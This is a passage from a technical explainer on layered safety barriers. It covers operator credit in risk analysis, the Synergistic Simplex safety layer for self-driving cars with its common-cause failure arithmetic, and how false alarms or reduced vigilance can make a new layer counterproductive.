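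Slowing the process is attractive when engineers cannot build a reliable sensor. Halving the pumping rate gives the tank operator 40 minutes instead of 20 to prevent an overfill, but each delivery takes twice as long. Designers of new plants can sometimes provide far more time without slowing production. GE Vernova designed its BWRX-300 nuclear reactor to need no operator action for 72 hours after a design basis accident, one the engineers planned for. The 72 hours may not apply to other accidents.

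A safe default stops the operation if nobody responds. This suits a fuel delivery, which can wait, but not an aircraft in flight, which cannot stop. Frequent requests for confirmation also encourage people to press the button without looking, which would raise the 10% in the table.

Removing the credit for the operator from the analysis changes nothing at the plant at first. With the credit, at the usual PFD of 0.1, the analysis would show 0.01 class B accidents a year, a fifth of the actual rate. Without it, the analysis would show 0.1, twice the actual rate. Overestimating the risk is the safer error, and a company that has to meet a target can then no longer count the operator as a layer to avoid buying another one.

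### A safety layer for a self-driving car

Designers may have to give a safety layer less information to keep it separate from the system it guards. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) studies this trade-off in simulated cars. A Simplex design pairs a complex system with a simpler, verifiable one that can override it. Here, the complex system is machine-learning software that drives the car, and the safety layer is a conventional program that finds obstacles with a laser scanner.

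The safety layer is certain to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height *y* meets the condition

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the scanner and the program's settings. The car has to be closer to detect a low obstacle than a high one, and this limits how fast it can go and still be sure of stopping. In an earlier version, Perception Simplex, the safety layer took no information from the learned software. It could not tell which lane an obstacle was in, so it also braked for harmless obstacles beside the car's path.

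Synergistic Simplex relaxes the separation by letting its safety layer use the learned software's lane detection, since lane detection and obstacle detection do not feed into each other. The safety layer may not use outputs that the guarded obstacle detector relies on, because one error there could defeat both layers. It also may not use anything calculated from the obstacle detector's results, because that would create a loop that the safety analysis does not cover.

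The researchers made the learned software miss a stationary obstacle and ran each design ten times. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the learned software alone crashed every time, and the two designs with a safety layer never crashed. When the obstacle was in the next lane, no car crashed, but the safety layers caused needless stops. The learned software alone finished all ten routes and Perception Simplex finished one. Synergistic Simplex finished seven because it used lane information to avoid most of the needless stops.

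The cost appears when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Let *f*₁ be the chance that a lane error makes the car act unsafely, *f*₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and *f*₃ the chance that the lane error also misleads the safety layer. The chance of an unsafe action is *f*₁ with Perception Simplex. With Synergistic Simplex it is

*f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃

If the three values are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the chance rises from 0.2 to 0.56, compared with 0.92 for a car without a safety layer. Bansal and colleagues describe the added risk as marginal and exclude such double failures from their guarantee. Whether it is marginal depends on how often the two functions fail together. Both use the same sensors and, in this experiment, belonged to the same driving model, so low sun or an unusual road surface could affect both. The researchers' definition of independence rules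 out one function feeding into the other, but not a common cause of failure.

The guarantee also holds only if the sensors work and obstacles stand still or move away. A class-by-layer table for this car would need a separate row for people crossing the road, as in Tempe, and the safety layer could not count as a proven barrier in that row.

### When a new layer makes matters worse

Frequent false alarms can cancel the benefit of a sensitive layer. Suppose a leak detector has a PFD of 0.1, but it stops deliveries so often that staff keep it switched off half the time. Its average PFD is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. A less sensitive detector with a PFD of 0.3 would protect the tank better if staff left it on. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking similarly gave up some protection to reduce false alarms.

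Each new layer also adds connections and settings that can fail in ways nobody has analysed. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-81* (1997) alerted American nuclear plants to safety control systems that could not function after a single failure, a weakness the original failure analyses had missed. A simple layer with few connections is easier to check, which is a reason to accept somewhat lower performance from it.

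Reduced care is most dangerous for hazards that the new layer does not cover. Suppose an operator misses half of all leaks, whether from the tank floor or the pipework outside. A new floor sensor misses only 10% of floor leaks, but the operator becomes less watchful and now misses 70% of both kinds. The share of floor leaks that go undetected still falls from 50% to 7%, because both barriers have to miss them. The share of undetected pipework leaks rises from 50% to 70%, because the operator is still the only barrier there.

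The total number of undetected leaks depends on how common each kind of leak is. If each kind occurs once in ten years, undetected leaks fall from 0.1 to 0.077 a year, and the sensor is worth having. If floor leaks occur only once in 50 years, the total rises from 0.06 to about 0.071 a year, and the sensor makes the site less safe. The site should therefore repeat its hidden tests for both pipework and floor leaks before relying on the sensor. The monitor in the 2022 car experiment similarly needed remeasuring after each change to the controller.
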